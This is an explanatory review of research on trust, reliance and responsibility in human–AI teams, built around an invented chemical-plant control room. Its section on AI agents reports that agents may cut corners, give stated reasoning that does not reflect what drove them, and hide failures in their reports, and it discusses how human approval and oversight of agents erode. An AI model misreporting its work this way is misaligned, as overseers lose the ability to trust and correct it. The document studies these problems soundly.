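# Trust, reliance and responsibility in human–AI teams that make operational decisions

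## Operators, AI systems and the meanings of trust and responsibility

People who run power grids, chemical plants, hospital wards and computer networks increasingly share the work with AI systems that process incoming data, flag problems, and recommend or take action. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined for decades how operators come to rely on automation in cockpits, factories and nuclear plants. Philosophers and lawyers have asked who deserves the credit or blame for what a person and a machine do together. AI connects these two questions because the person with final authority over a decision may lack the time or independent information to exercise it.

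### A control room at night

A chemical plant might have one operator on the night shift, assisted by an AI system that monitors several thousand sensors for temperature, pressure, flow rate and vibration. The system raises an alarm when the pattern of readings departs from normal and recommends a response, up to shutting down a reactor. When it recommends a shutdown, the operator has perhaps ten minutes to decide. Ignoring a correct alarm could let a vessel rupture, while obeying a false one would lose the plant days of production.

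Although the case is invented, its elements are real. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, written by the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) with seven partner agencies, lists similar uses of AI in the computers that control physical processes. These include models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators, and models that feed recommendations into supervisory systems. In the experiment in *Managing the unexpected* (2025), four groups of 23 people, mostly chemical engineering students, worked in a simulated control room with different levels of support, including a filter for non-critical alarms and an AI decision-support system. GridOptions, a tool of this kind, is already in use in electricity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*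 (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid.

The operator's choice is an operational decision, meaning one that recurs, comes under time pressure and has real consequences. Recurrence forms habits, and the operator has seen this system's alarms many times before tonight. Under time pressure, every minute spent checking delays action. A loan officer with eighty files in the queue makes operational decisions too, even if no single file has a ten-minute limit. Time pressure also varies within an industry. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that staff who plan air traffic flows up to seven days ahead have ample time to review an automated recommendation, unlike a controller with two aircraft on converging paths.

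### What the AI does and what is left to the operator

The word "automation" is too coarse to describe what happens in that control room. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions, and designers can set the level of automation for each one separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

| Function | In the control room |
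|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors and the AI system collect the readings |
| Analysing it | The AI classifies the pattern as a developing fault |
| Choosing an action | The AI recommends a shutdown; the operator accepts or refuses |
| Carrying it out | The operator triggers the shutdown sequence |

Which functions the AI performs can matter more than how much it does. If it gathers all the information, the operator has nothing to check its alarms against. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise plants to train staff to use other sources, such as separate temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

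If the AI also analyses and chooses, the operator's job changes less obviously, from making decisions to supervising them. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that most recommendation systems automate a decision their designers meant only to support, because the person starts from the system's answer and works backwards to judge whether it makes sense. They describe an alternative, "evaluative AI", which sets out evidence for and against each option and recommends none. GridOptions works this way. In the chemical plant, the screen would show which readings point to a real fault and which to a broken sensor, and the operator would draw the conclusion herself.

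Holmberg and colleagues' paper is conceptual and includes no experiment. They accept high automation where stakes are low or time is short. This is hard to apply to the night operator, who has little time but faces high stakes.

The operator can also be involved in different ways for the same function. Under *approval of each action*, nothing happens until she consents, as with the shutdown. Under *monitoring and intervention*, the AI acts by itself, for example by adjusting the feed valves all night, and she steps in if something looks wrong. Her silence then counts as consent. The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that to intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that action is necessary and enough control to take it.

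The newest form is *setting goals for an agent*, software that draws up a plan and executes it. The operator might ask for unit 3 at 80% load by six o'clock and leave the steps to the agent. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" in such systems, in which the agent can misread the goal, plan on a false assumption, fail when it uses a tool, or cut corners on a task that looks complete. An operator who approved the goal has not approved any of that. For plant control, the agencies still advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they hold that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there.

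Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the people who perform a task with an AI from the people who oversee that work. In a hospital, the radiologist who reads a flagged scan performs the task, while a senior colleague who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who tracks the model's accuracy oversee it. The lone night operator does both jobs.

### Trust, reliance and dependence

Trust is an attitude, the extent to which the operator expects the AI to do its part well in uncertain conditions. Reliance is the operator's behaviour when she follows the AI's output, or does not check for herself because the AI is monitoring. AI dependence is a property of the team and its task, the degree to which the team needs the AI to do the job at all or to do it in time.

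Trust and reliance can easily differ in the control room. Suppose the system raised two false alarms last month and the operator now thinks poorly of it. At three in the morning she still cannot read several thousand sensors in ten minutes, so she shuts the reactor down on its advice. She trusts the system little but relies on it completely, because the team depends heavily on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, makes the same point: a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. Conversely, a day-shift colleague may think the system is excellent but rely on it little, because plant rules require a manual reading before any shutdown.

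Dependence on AI and over-reliance on it are different but easy to confuse. A team can depend heavily on its AI and still check it well, and a team can also over-rely on an AI it could easily do without. The second happens, for example, if nobody checks three gauges on the wall because the screen is green. In their guidance, the agencies treat both problems under the heading "AI dependency". They warn that operators who rely too much on AI will miss safety information when the AI misses it, and will lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

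Reliance is appropriate if the operator follows the AI when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers have built several competing measures of all three. Agreement with the AI is only weak evidence of reliance, because an operator who shuts down a reactor after the AI recommends it may have reached the same conclusion from her own gauges.

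Over-reliance produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem that the AI did not flag, such as rising pressure that triggers no alarm. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by shutting down a healthy reactor because of a failed sensor. Dismissing a correct alarm is under-reliance, which repeated false alarms encourage. Omission and commission errors stem partly from automation bias, which means giving an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants, and complacency, which means checking a system less often than its fault rate and the stakes warrant.

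The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites classic flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made two kinds of error. They failed to act on problems the automated system had missed, or they followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking them. Error rates reached around 55% in scenarios where the information that exposed the fault was available to the pilots. The studies concern an older generation of cockpit automation, so the figure is not an estimate for current AI.

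### Four kinds of responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can mean at least four things, which Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, drawing on philosophy and law. Role responsibility consists of the duties that an organisation assigns to a person in advance. Causal responsibility is how much a party's own input shaped the outcome. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit, and legal liability means being required by law to bear a penalty or pay for harm.

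Suppose that on another night the reactor did rupture, and no alarm came. Weeks earlier, the AI's vendor had retrained the model, and the new version no longer detected slow pressure rises in that type of vessel. The plant manager knew it had missed two such rises, but he kept the system in service and cancelled the hourly gauge round to cut a post. The operator's job description made her answerable for the reactor's safety.

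The operator has role responsibility. The vendor's retraining has the largest share of causal responsibility, and the cancelled gauge round has a further share. Moral blame falls naturally on the manager, who knew of the danger and could have acted. The company that owns the plant may well have to pay for the damage, though that depends on the jurisdiction. Investigators who consider only whose job it was will identify the operator but learn almost nothing about why the vessel burst.

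Douer and Meyer give three reasons why an operator's duties can outrun her influence:

- She may lack authority, for instance because only the manager can order a shutdown.
- She may have the authority but be unable to use it well, because she cannot see how the AI arrived at its output.
- She may be free to overrule everything and still barely change the odds of a bad outcome, because those odds depend mostly on the AI and the plant.

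The law may still hold her fully responsible, and Madeleine Elish calls an operator in that position a "moral crumple zone". The opposite worry is a responsibility gap, where no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible for a harm.

Official guidance does not resolve these problems. The cybersecurity agencies write that "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Few would disagree, but the statement does not specify which humans, or in which of the four senses they are responsible. The agencies' practical advice is more useful. They say owners should define the roles of developers, data owners and users beforehand, so that nobody has to argue about them after an incident.

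### Trust in whom, and what counts as a team

Trust involves both someone who trusts and someone or something they trust. An operator may trust the alarm system, doubt the colleague who wrote the handover note, and still have confidence in the crew as a whole because its members check one another. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) draws on work by Georganta and Ulfert, who showed that researchers can separate trust in an individual teammate from trust in the team in groups that include an AI.

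These forms of trust also do not change together. In the experiment reported in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants took advice from a human expert whose work an AI assistant checked. When participants saw errors, they trusted the expert less, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. The paper cautions that this result may not hold for an AI whose reliability varies.

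The word "team" needs the same care, because much of the research that uses it involves no group of people. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experiments on human–AI teaming and found five distinct types of team. The most common set-up, used in 34 papers, was one human with one AI. In 20 papers, the goal was to win a game. Their search ended in April 2025, so the AI in these experiments is a generation or more behind current systems.

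Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, audited the full texts of 86 papers from this literature. They found that 27 involved one person paired with one AI, and 23 involved teams in which several people worked together as peers. The rest were studies of workplace and clinical workflows, a few studies of classroom and governance settings, reviews, and papers that didn't make clear how the people were organized. A paper's vocabulary did not reliably show which arrangement it covered, as 14 of the 27 papers on pairs used terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" for their outcomes. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output.

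In one medical study in the audit, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support. In another, physicians and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive-care teams with an AI agent. Only the intensive-care study observed clinicians working with one another, so a review that grouped both under "AI improves clinical teamwork" would misdescribe the endoscopy study.

Abstracts are not enough to identify a paper's human arrangement. Shi and colleagues had two current language models classify the papers from titles, abstracts and other surface information, in four runs. Where all four runs agreed on the arrangement, the full text contradicted them in 34% of cases. Human readers also found the task hard. Before adjudication, one pair of coders agreed on the arrangement for 9 of 16 shared papers and another pair for 7 of 15. The team chose its 86 papers for variety, so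 the counts do not measure how common each arrangement is in the field.

The one-person experiments are still the closer match for the control room on most nights, because the operator sits alone with her AI. They bear directly on whether she would follow a bad recommendation, although results from games and laboratory tasks should count for less because those tasks involve no physical danger. We cannot learn from them whether a day crew of four would object to the same recommendation, or whether each member would assume that someone else had checked it.

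## The view that operators can learn when to rely on the AI

Many human factors researchers trace both over-reliance and under-reliance to a mismatch between the operator's trust and the AI's reliability. They call a good match *calibration*. If they are right, giving operators better information about where the AI succeeds and fails should reduce both errors, so a plant would not have to accept more of one to get less of the other.

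### From trust to reliance

The idea goes back to Muir (1987), who modelled trust in machines on trust between people. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated pasteurisation plant. The operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. This fits the calibration view, since operators can observe the automation's competence and a plant can give them figures on it.

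Muir and Moray also reported from those experiments that trust began as faith in the machine and only later came to depend on its observed behaviour. FORRT's replication atlas, a catalogue of repeated studies, lists a 2021 replication of this finding as failed. The dispute is about the order in which trust develops, but calibration requires only that trust respond to performance at some point.

An operator's use of automation also depends on whether she thinks she could do better by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a doctoral thesis under Moray, reported four experiments on a simulated plant with three automatic controllers. A model combining the operators' trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in their use of the controllers, though trust and self-confidence alone would explain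 less.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that states the calibration view most fully, reports Lee and Moray's finding that operators with high self-confidence and low trust leaned towards manual control, while those with low self-confidence leaned towards the automatic controller. An operator therefore needs to judge both the AI and herself accurately, and her judgement of herself can be badly wrong. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

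Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefits of automation.

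Parasuraman and Riley attribute some of this to designers and managers. They use the term *abuse* for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on the people who must work with it. They argue that false alarms are a common cause of disuse and often arise because designers ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs in one hour out of every 1,000, and the AI catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in only 2% of healthy hours. The operator will still hear roughly 20 false alarms for each real one.

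### What the operator has to know

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its record of correct and false alarms. *Process* is how it works, including which sensor patterns trigger an alarm. *Purpose* is what its designers built it for. An operator who knows that the designers never intended the system for start-ups has reason to doubt it during one, even if she has never seen it fail.

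Besides a correct overall level of trust, Lee and See require good resolution and specificity. Trust has good *resolution* if it changes as much as the automation's capability does. It has good *specificity* if it applies to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. Before the reactor rupture described earlier, an operator could have known the system's average accuracy exactly and still have relied on it for the one type of vessel where it had stopped working.

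Studies suggest that people can learn distinctions of this kind. Lee and See cite one in which training helped air traffic controllers match their trust in a decision aid to the situations where it was reliable. In another, pilots who knew that an aircraft predictor was imperfect divided their attention well between its output and the raw data. Predictability also helps, since a small fault with erratic effects lowered operators' trust more than a large, constant one. People also kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, presumably because they could work around it.

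But the learning can stall. An operator who switches an automatic controller off can no longer see how well it would have performed, so she can't find out whether her distrust is justified. If she trusts the controller highly, she may check it less often and miss its occasional faults.

Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They want displays to show the automation's past performance and how it varied with the situation, and training to cover its expected reliability. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable algorithm may sometimes produce a better team if operators can understand it. Researchers have since tested many explanations and prompts meant to produce appropriate trust, with mixed results.

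### The operator and the AI as two detectors

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on ambiguous evidence, defines "appropriate" more exactly. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use it to describe a person working with an alarm. Both the person and the alarm are imperfect detectors because readings from faulty and healthy equipment overlap.

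A detector's *sensitivity*, written d′, is its ability to tell a fault from no fault. It equals the distance between the average reading with a fault and the average reading without one, measured in standard deviations. A detector with a sensitivity of zero does no better than chance.

The *threshold*, written β, is how strong the evidence must be before the detector declares a fault. If β is 10, the operator acts only when her readings are at least ten times as likely under a fault as without one. The best threshold depends on how common faults are and what each mistake costs:

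β = ((1 − p) / p) × (C_false / C_miss)

Here p is the probability of a fault before the operator considers her own readings. C_false is the loss from shutting down a healthy reactor instead of leaving it alone, and C_miss is the loss from ignoring a real fault instead of acting on it. The threshold is higher when faults are rare and lower when missing one would cause a large loss.

The AI's output changes p. An ideal operator lowers her threshold for acting after an alarm, because a fault is then more likely, and raises it when the AI is silent, because a fault is then less likely. For the invented plant above, suppose a missed fault costs 100 times as much as a needless shutdown.

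| AI output | Chance of a fault | Best threshold for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| No AI installed | 1 in 1,000 | about 10 |
| Alarm | about 1 in 21 | about 0.2 |
| Silence | about 1 in 98,000 | about 980 |

Although 20 of every 21 alarms are false, the operator should shut the reactor down after an alarm unless her own readings favour a healthy reactor by more than five to one. An operator who follows this rule will often act on wrong advice, and anyone who judged her afterwards, case by case, would record over-reliance, even though her decisions were the best available at the time.

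The calculation assumes that her readings add information to the AI's. If both depend on the same broken sensor, her agreement adds no evidence that the alarm is correct.

Douer and Meyer tested how close people come to the ideal, in an experiment they designed mainly to measure how much a person contributes to a joint decision. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors who had to reject defective items, shown as rectangles that were longer on average than the good ones. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict. The researchers set each participant's sensitivity by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped, and every participant worked with both a weak and a strong system.

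An ideal participant rejects shorter rectangles after a red light than after a green one. The gap between the two cutoff lengths, in standard deviations, measures how much weight a participant gives the light.

| Participant's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Best gap | Average actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

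After 50 practice trials with each system, participants gave the strong one more weight than the weak one, so they had learned something about both. They still gave the strong system too little weight. With it, the less able participants reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0, below the 2.3 that the system achieved alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Where person and system both had a sensitivity of 2.3, the pair reached 2.6, which was better than either alone but below the possible 3.0.

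This is decent support for the claim that people can learn when to rely on the AI, but only under conditions that favor learning. Participants found out immediately whether each answer was correct, and 40% of the items were defective. The night operator may wait months for a real fault, and if she shuts down in time she may never learn whether the vessel would have burst.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

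Most experiments with AI advice use a simpler method, in which the participant gives an answer, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final choice. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced for this design in 2023. Both use only cases where the participant's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong, or the reverse.

*Relative AI reliance* is the share of the operator's initial errors that correct AI advice repairs. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of wrong AI advice that an initially correct operator resists. Suppose an operator and an AI assess the same 1,000 cases:

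| Who is right at first | Cases | Right after the operator's final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 700 | 700 |
| Only the AI | 200 | 180 |
| Only the operator | 50 | 15 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 895 |

The operator accepts 180 of the 200 useful corrections, so her relative AI reliance is 90%. She resists only 15 of the 50 pieces of bad advice, which gives a relative self-reliance of 30%. She would have got 750 cases right alone, and the AI would have got 900. A team that always chose the right answer when either party had it would get 950 right.

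The AI has improved the operator's results by 145 cases, but the team does slightly worse than the AI would alone, because her refusals saved 15 cases and lost 20. A defender of calibration would focus on the 35 cases in which she abandoned a right answer, though a manager who looked only at the totals might conclude that she should stop refusing. If she learned to keep 30 instead of 15 of the 50 answers she had right when the AI was wrong, and still accepted the same 180 corrections, the team would get 910 cases right, more than the AI would alone.

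General advice to be more sceptical might not achieve this, because she could start to reject good corrections too. If she becomes more or less willing to follow the AI overall, one measure tends to improve while the other gets worse. To improve both, she has to get better at telling good advice from bad in each case. A single accuracy figure for the AI gives her little help with that, so the argument depends heavily on Lee and See's requirement of specificity.

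The result also depends on the scoring. An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts over-reliance whenever a person gives a wrong final answer after wrong advice. By that standard, our operator over-relied in 85 of the 100 cases where the AI was wrong. The measures from Schemmer and colleagues exclude the 50 cases she would have got wrong anyway and count 35 failures in the other 50. Of the 22 experiments in the review, ten used the traditional view and ten used the newer one. The other two assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the person's decision.

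Many of the experiments collected ratings of trust or confidence, which are easier to obtain than measures of reliance. Raees and Papangelis argue that such ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate, which depends on what the operator does in particular cases. Two operators could both rate the AI six out of seven and accept the same 180 corrections, but if one resists 15 pieces of bad advice and the other 40, their teams would get 895 and 920 cases right, respectively. People may also rate a system highly because it agrees with them, even when both are wrong.

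The behavioural measures are precise, but they rest on limited evidence. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and Raees and Papangelis note that few tracked how reliance changed with repeated use. The experiments are therefore better evidence about a person's first encounters with an AI than about what a trained operator can learn over a year.

### When the operator has no first answer

These measures suit a radiologist who reads a scan before she sees the AI's opinion, but they fit the control room badly. The night operator has formed no judgement about the several thousand sensor readings before the alarm sounds, so nobody can tell whether the AI changed her mind. When the AI raises no alarm, she may not make a decision at all, and an omission error leaves no pair of answers to compare. The plant could make her record her own judgement first, but that would use up some of her ten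 minutes and turn her job into a different one.

The best reply is that calibration can be measured without an initial answer, as in Douer and Meyer's method. An experimenter who knows what evidence the operator saw, what the AI indicated, what the operator did and whether a fault was present can estimate the operator's threshold when the AI gives an alarm and when it gives none, then compare both with the ideal. A plant could do this by inserting faults in a simulator, but it would have to insert them far more often than they really occur, which changes the best threshold. The exercise would probably give a fair picture of how well operators tell faults from false alarms, but a poorer one of how they behave after many uneventful nights.

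Researchers can also score the decision to let the AI act unsupervised. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI agents. On some questions an agent could answer for its team without review, and a wrong answer could cost points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game if they no longer trusted it to answer alone. The researchers compared each team's points with an estimate of what it would have won under other choices, including the best possible timing.

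Eight of the nine teams gained by muting agents, and those eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it, as the calibration view predicts. On a second type of question, where the humans did answer first, the error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. This fall is consistent with the players learning when to use the AI, though they may just have improved at the game.

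The same experiment shows two obstacles. When humans and AI disagreed, the agents' stated confidence was almost no help in picking the right answer, so players lacked good information when they needed it. The agents used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models may give better confidence scores. The second obstacle is timing. 73% of the decisions to mute an agent came later than was ideal, when the agent might already have lost its team points. A quiz team can tolerate discovering an agent's weakness that way, but a plant would have to find it before the operator's shift began, through tests or the records of other plants.

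## The view that people cannot reliably supervise an AI that is nearly always right

Some researchers hold that an operator could know exactly how reliable an AI is and still miss its mistakes. They disagree with the calibration view, that over-reliance is a misjudgement better information can correct, because they think the problem is the job itself. The operator has to wait for a failure that almost never happens, recognise it when it does, and then do by hand a task she no longer practises.

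### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial process control, is the classic statement of this argument. Bainbridge argued that automating a process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, which Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a practitioner's guide to the paper, describes as "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These tasks include the hardest one, taking over when the automation fails.

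To take over, an operator needs to know how the plant behaves in general and what it is doing right now. She learns how it behaves by running it and seeing the results, which automation gives her fewer chances to do. Learning its current state takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The night operator in the chemical plant has only ten minutes to both catch up on the reactor's condition and decide what to do about it.

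Watching the plant more closely beforehand would help, but people are bad at it. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog commentary on the paper, quotes Bainbridge on vigilance experiments from around 1950. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Control rooms therefore use automatic alarms. In the chemical plant the AI is the alarm, so if it misses a fault, nothing prompts the operator to look.

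Strauch (2017), a retired member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, concluded in the review *Ironies of Automation* that the problems Bainbridge raised remained unsolved after three and a half decades of research and accident investigations. The same worry now extends to office work. A World Economic Forum article on the "oversight paradox" raises the question of when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, instead of writing them, would stop noticing a strategic omission.

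*The Institutional Window* (2026) expresses the loss of practice as a formula, which it takes from Singh and colleagues:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here h is the smallest share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill. The AI fails at rate π, people learn from its failures at rate φ, and unused skill fades at rate γ. When the AI is more reliable, people have fewer failures to learn from, so h rises. According to the paper, a radiology department would need its radiologists to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive input from the AI.

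That figure assumes that people learn only from failures. *The Institutional Window* finds that if people also learn something from checking correct outputs, the required share still rises as the AI improves, unless they learn as much from a correct output as from a failure. But the size of the rise depends heavily on how much they learn from correct outputs. The table uses invented rates, with learning from failures ten times as fast as forgetting.

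| AI failure rate | Share of cases needed if only failures teach | Share needed if correct outputs teach half as much as failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 15% |
| 1% | 91% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 17% |

In the right-hand column, a hundredfold improvement in the AI hardly changes how much practice people need. The worry about skill is therefore much stronger for an operator who only watches the AI than for one who works out her own answer and compares it with the AI's.

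### Complacency as a division of attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when an operator has several tasks at once and her manual tasks compete with the automated one for her attention. This explanation differs from the laziness or blind faith that the word "complacency" suggests.

The night operator also has a maintenance permit to sign, a contractor on the phone and a pump that she controls by hand. Something goes wrong within minutes if she ignores the pump, but on almost any night she can ignore the AI without consequence. Even if she doubts the AI, she can still stop watching it because her other work is more urgent.

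If the AI's fault rate falls by 90%, an operator can reasonably check it less. But she decides how much to check based on many shifts without faults, which cannot teach her how serious a rare fault would be. Giving her fewer other tasks would free her attention, but she would then be back to watching a display where nothing happens.

### What it costs to keep someone looking

Economists have reached a similar conclusion without assuming any lapse of attention. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes work by Susan Athey and her colleagues showing that a better AI can leave a firm worse off if its staff try less hard as a result. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School developed the idea in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), which models what an employer must pay for careful checking.

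Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version that contains Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. The AI gives a wrong output with probability p. A worker chooses how much effort, e, to put into checking, which costs her c(e), and she catches a wrong output with probability q(e). The final output is therefore correct with probability

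1 − p(1 − q(e))

The employer cannot see effort, so it pays a reward R for each correct output. A little more effort raises the worker's expected pay by R × p × q′(e) and costs her c′(e), where the dashes mean the change per extra unit of effort. She stops where the two are equal, so to get a given level of effort the employer must offer

R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e))

The error rate p is in the denominator. If the AI makes a tenth as many errors, the reward has to be ten times as large.

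The rarer faults are, the larger the reward an operator needs for each one she finds to make checking worth her effort. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each check takes effort she values at $1 and that checking finds 80% of faults. If 10% of outputs are faulty, she finds a fault in 8% of checks, so the reward must exceed $12.50 per fault found. If 0.1% are faulty, it must exceed $1,250.

How much this costs the employer depends on what it pays for:

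| Faulty outputs | Minimum reward | Cost per 1,000 outputs, paid per fault found | Cost per 1,000 outputs, paid per correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $1,000, for 80 faults | $12,250 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $1,000, for 0.8 of a fault on average | about $1.25 million |

The right-hand column corresponds to the model. Most of the money there pays for outputs that would have been correct anyway, because the employer looks only at whether the result was right. Paying for each fault found avoids this on average, but the operator then earns less than one bonus per 1,000 checks, and few people would work carefully for such an uncertain reward. Yin and colleagues also show that every payment rule based only on the accuracy of the final outputs has the problem, although the minimum cost they derive for the general case rises more slowly than 1/p.

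The checks could still be well worth making. If a missed fault cost the plant $1 million, a check that took $1 worth of the operator's effort would save the plant $800 on average, even at the lower fault rate. However, the savings go to the plant rather than to the operator who does the checking.

According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, a rational firm in this position may delay adopting the better AI, use it without human checking and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Related models give less simple results. In one by Siderius and colleagues, cited in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), the pay that maximises profit neither rises nor falls steadily as the AI improves.

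Some experimental evidence supports the claim that effort falls. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants tried less hard when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. This combination could arise if participants saw little point in checking carefully, but not if they trusted the AI blindly.

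Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who have no biases and find that some still delegate more and check less than their institution would want. In their model, a tiny difference in two workers' ability to verify an output may lead to very different behaviour. If the model is right, teaching operators the AI's true error rate would not be enough to ensure adequate checking, since operators who know that errors are rare have more reason to skip the check.

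All of these models assume that a worker weighs only her pay against her effort. That is fair for someone labelling images for a few cents each, but it fits the night operator less well, because she works near the reactor and has her own reasons to care whether it ruptures.

### Why agents make the job harder

An operator who judges an alarm has one output to assess. An agent that has to bring unit 3 to 80% load by six o'clock might read a dozen records, draw up a plan, revise it, and adjust valves and pumps. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people can't sustain the supervision such a system demands, and that supervising it wears down their ability to supervise.

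To judge whether the next step is safe, the overseer first has to work out the agent's goal, what it has done so far, which tools it used and what it plans to do next. She did not do the work herself, and this information arrives faster than she can read it. Some of it may be wrong, since an agent's stated reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions, and its reports can hide failures.

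Agents also ask for permission repeatedly. After dozens of harmless requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They cite research in which experienced software developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests do not cover the mistake.

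The overseer's skill also fades, as Bainbridge warned, and a newcomer may never acquire it. Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that older automation did not pose. Developers often train AI models on human feedback. If they count a tired overseer's quick approvals as signs of good work, training could favour confident, easily skimmed plans, which overseers would approve even faster. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not observed it in a deployed system.

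Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a plan already under way. This shows that supervising an agent is harder, but not that people cannot learn to do it. They also reject the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, because explanations help only readers who still have the attention and knowledge to examine them. Much of their evidence comes from coding, essay writing and users' own reports, so it applies to control rooms only by analogy.

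Some practitioners hold this view about human approval of AI agents' actions. Lyons (2026), in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, interviewed Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, for The Register. Brandwine said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do it well at first but soon do it poorly. He would keep human approval for cases that absolutely need it and would not use it at high speed. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* lists among the causes alarm fatigue and "normalization of deviance", the habit of accepting departures from a rule because nothing bad has happened yet. Brandwine bases his claim on experience and offers no measurement, and Amazon, which sells agent software, would benefit if customers required fewer approvals.

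### Forms of oversight that avoid the problem

The argument shows that vigilance is demanding for a person who inspects one output after another and almost never finds anything wrong. Because it covers only that kind of oversight, it does not show that every form fails.

Yin and colleagues change that situation by having the employer plant errors in a small, random share of the AI's outputs and pay a bonus for each one the worker corrects. The reward then depends on how many errors the employer plants. With the invented figures above and errors planted in 5% of outputs, a bonus just over $25 is enough no matter how good the AI becomes.

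Yin and colleagues prove this for rational workers and test it on survey and protein data, using formulas to model the workers' behaviour. The test therefore doesn't show whether real operators would respond the same way. Inserting deliberate errors is also easier in a queue of documents than in a live plant, where a false alarm could cause a real shutdown. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend deliberate errors, among many other design measures.

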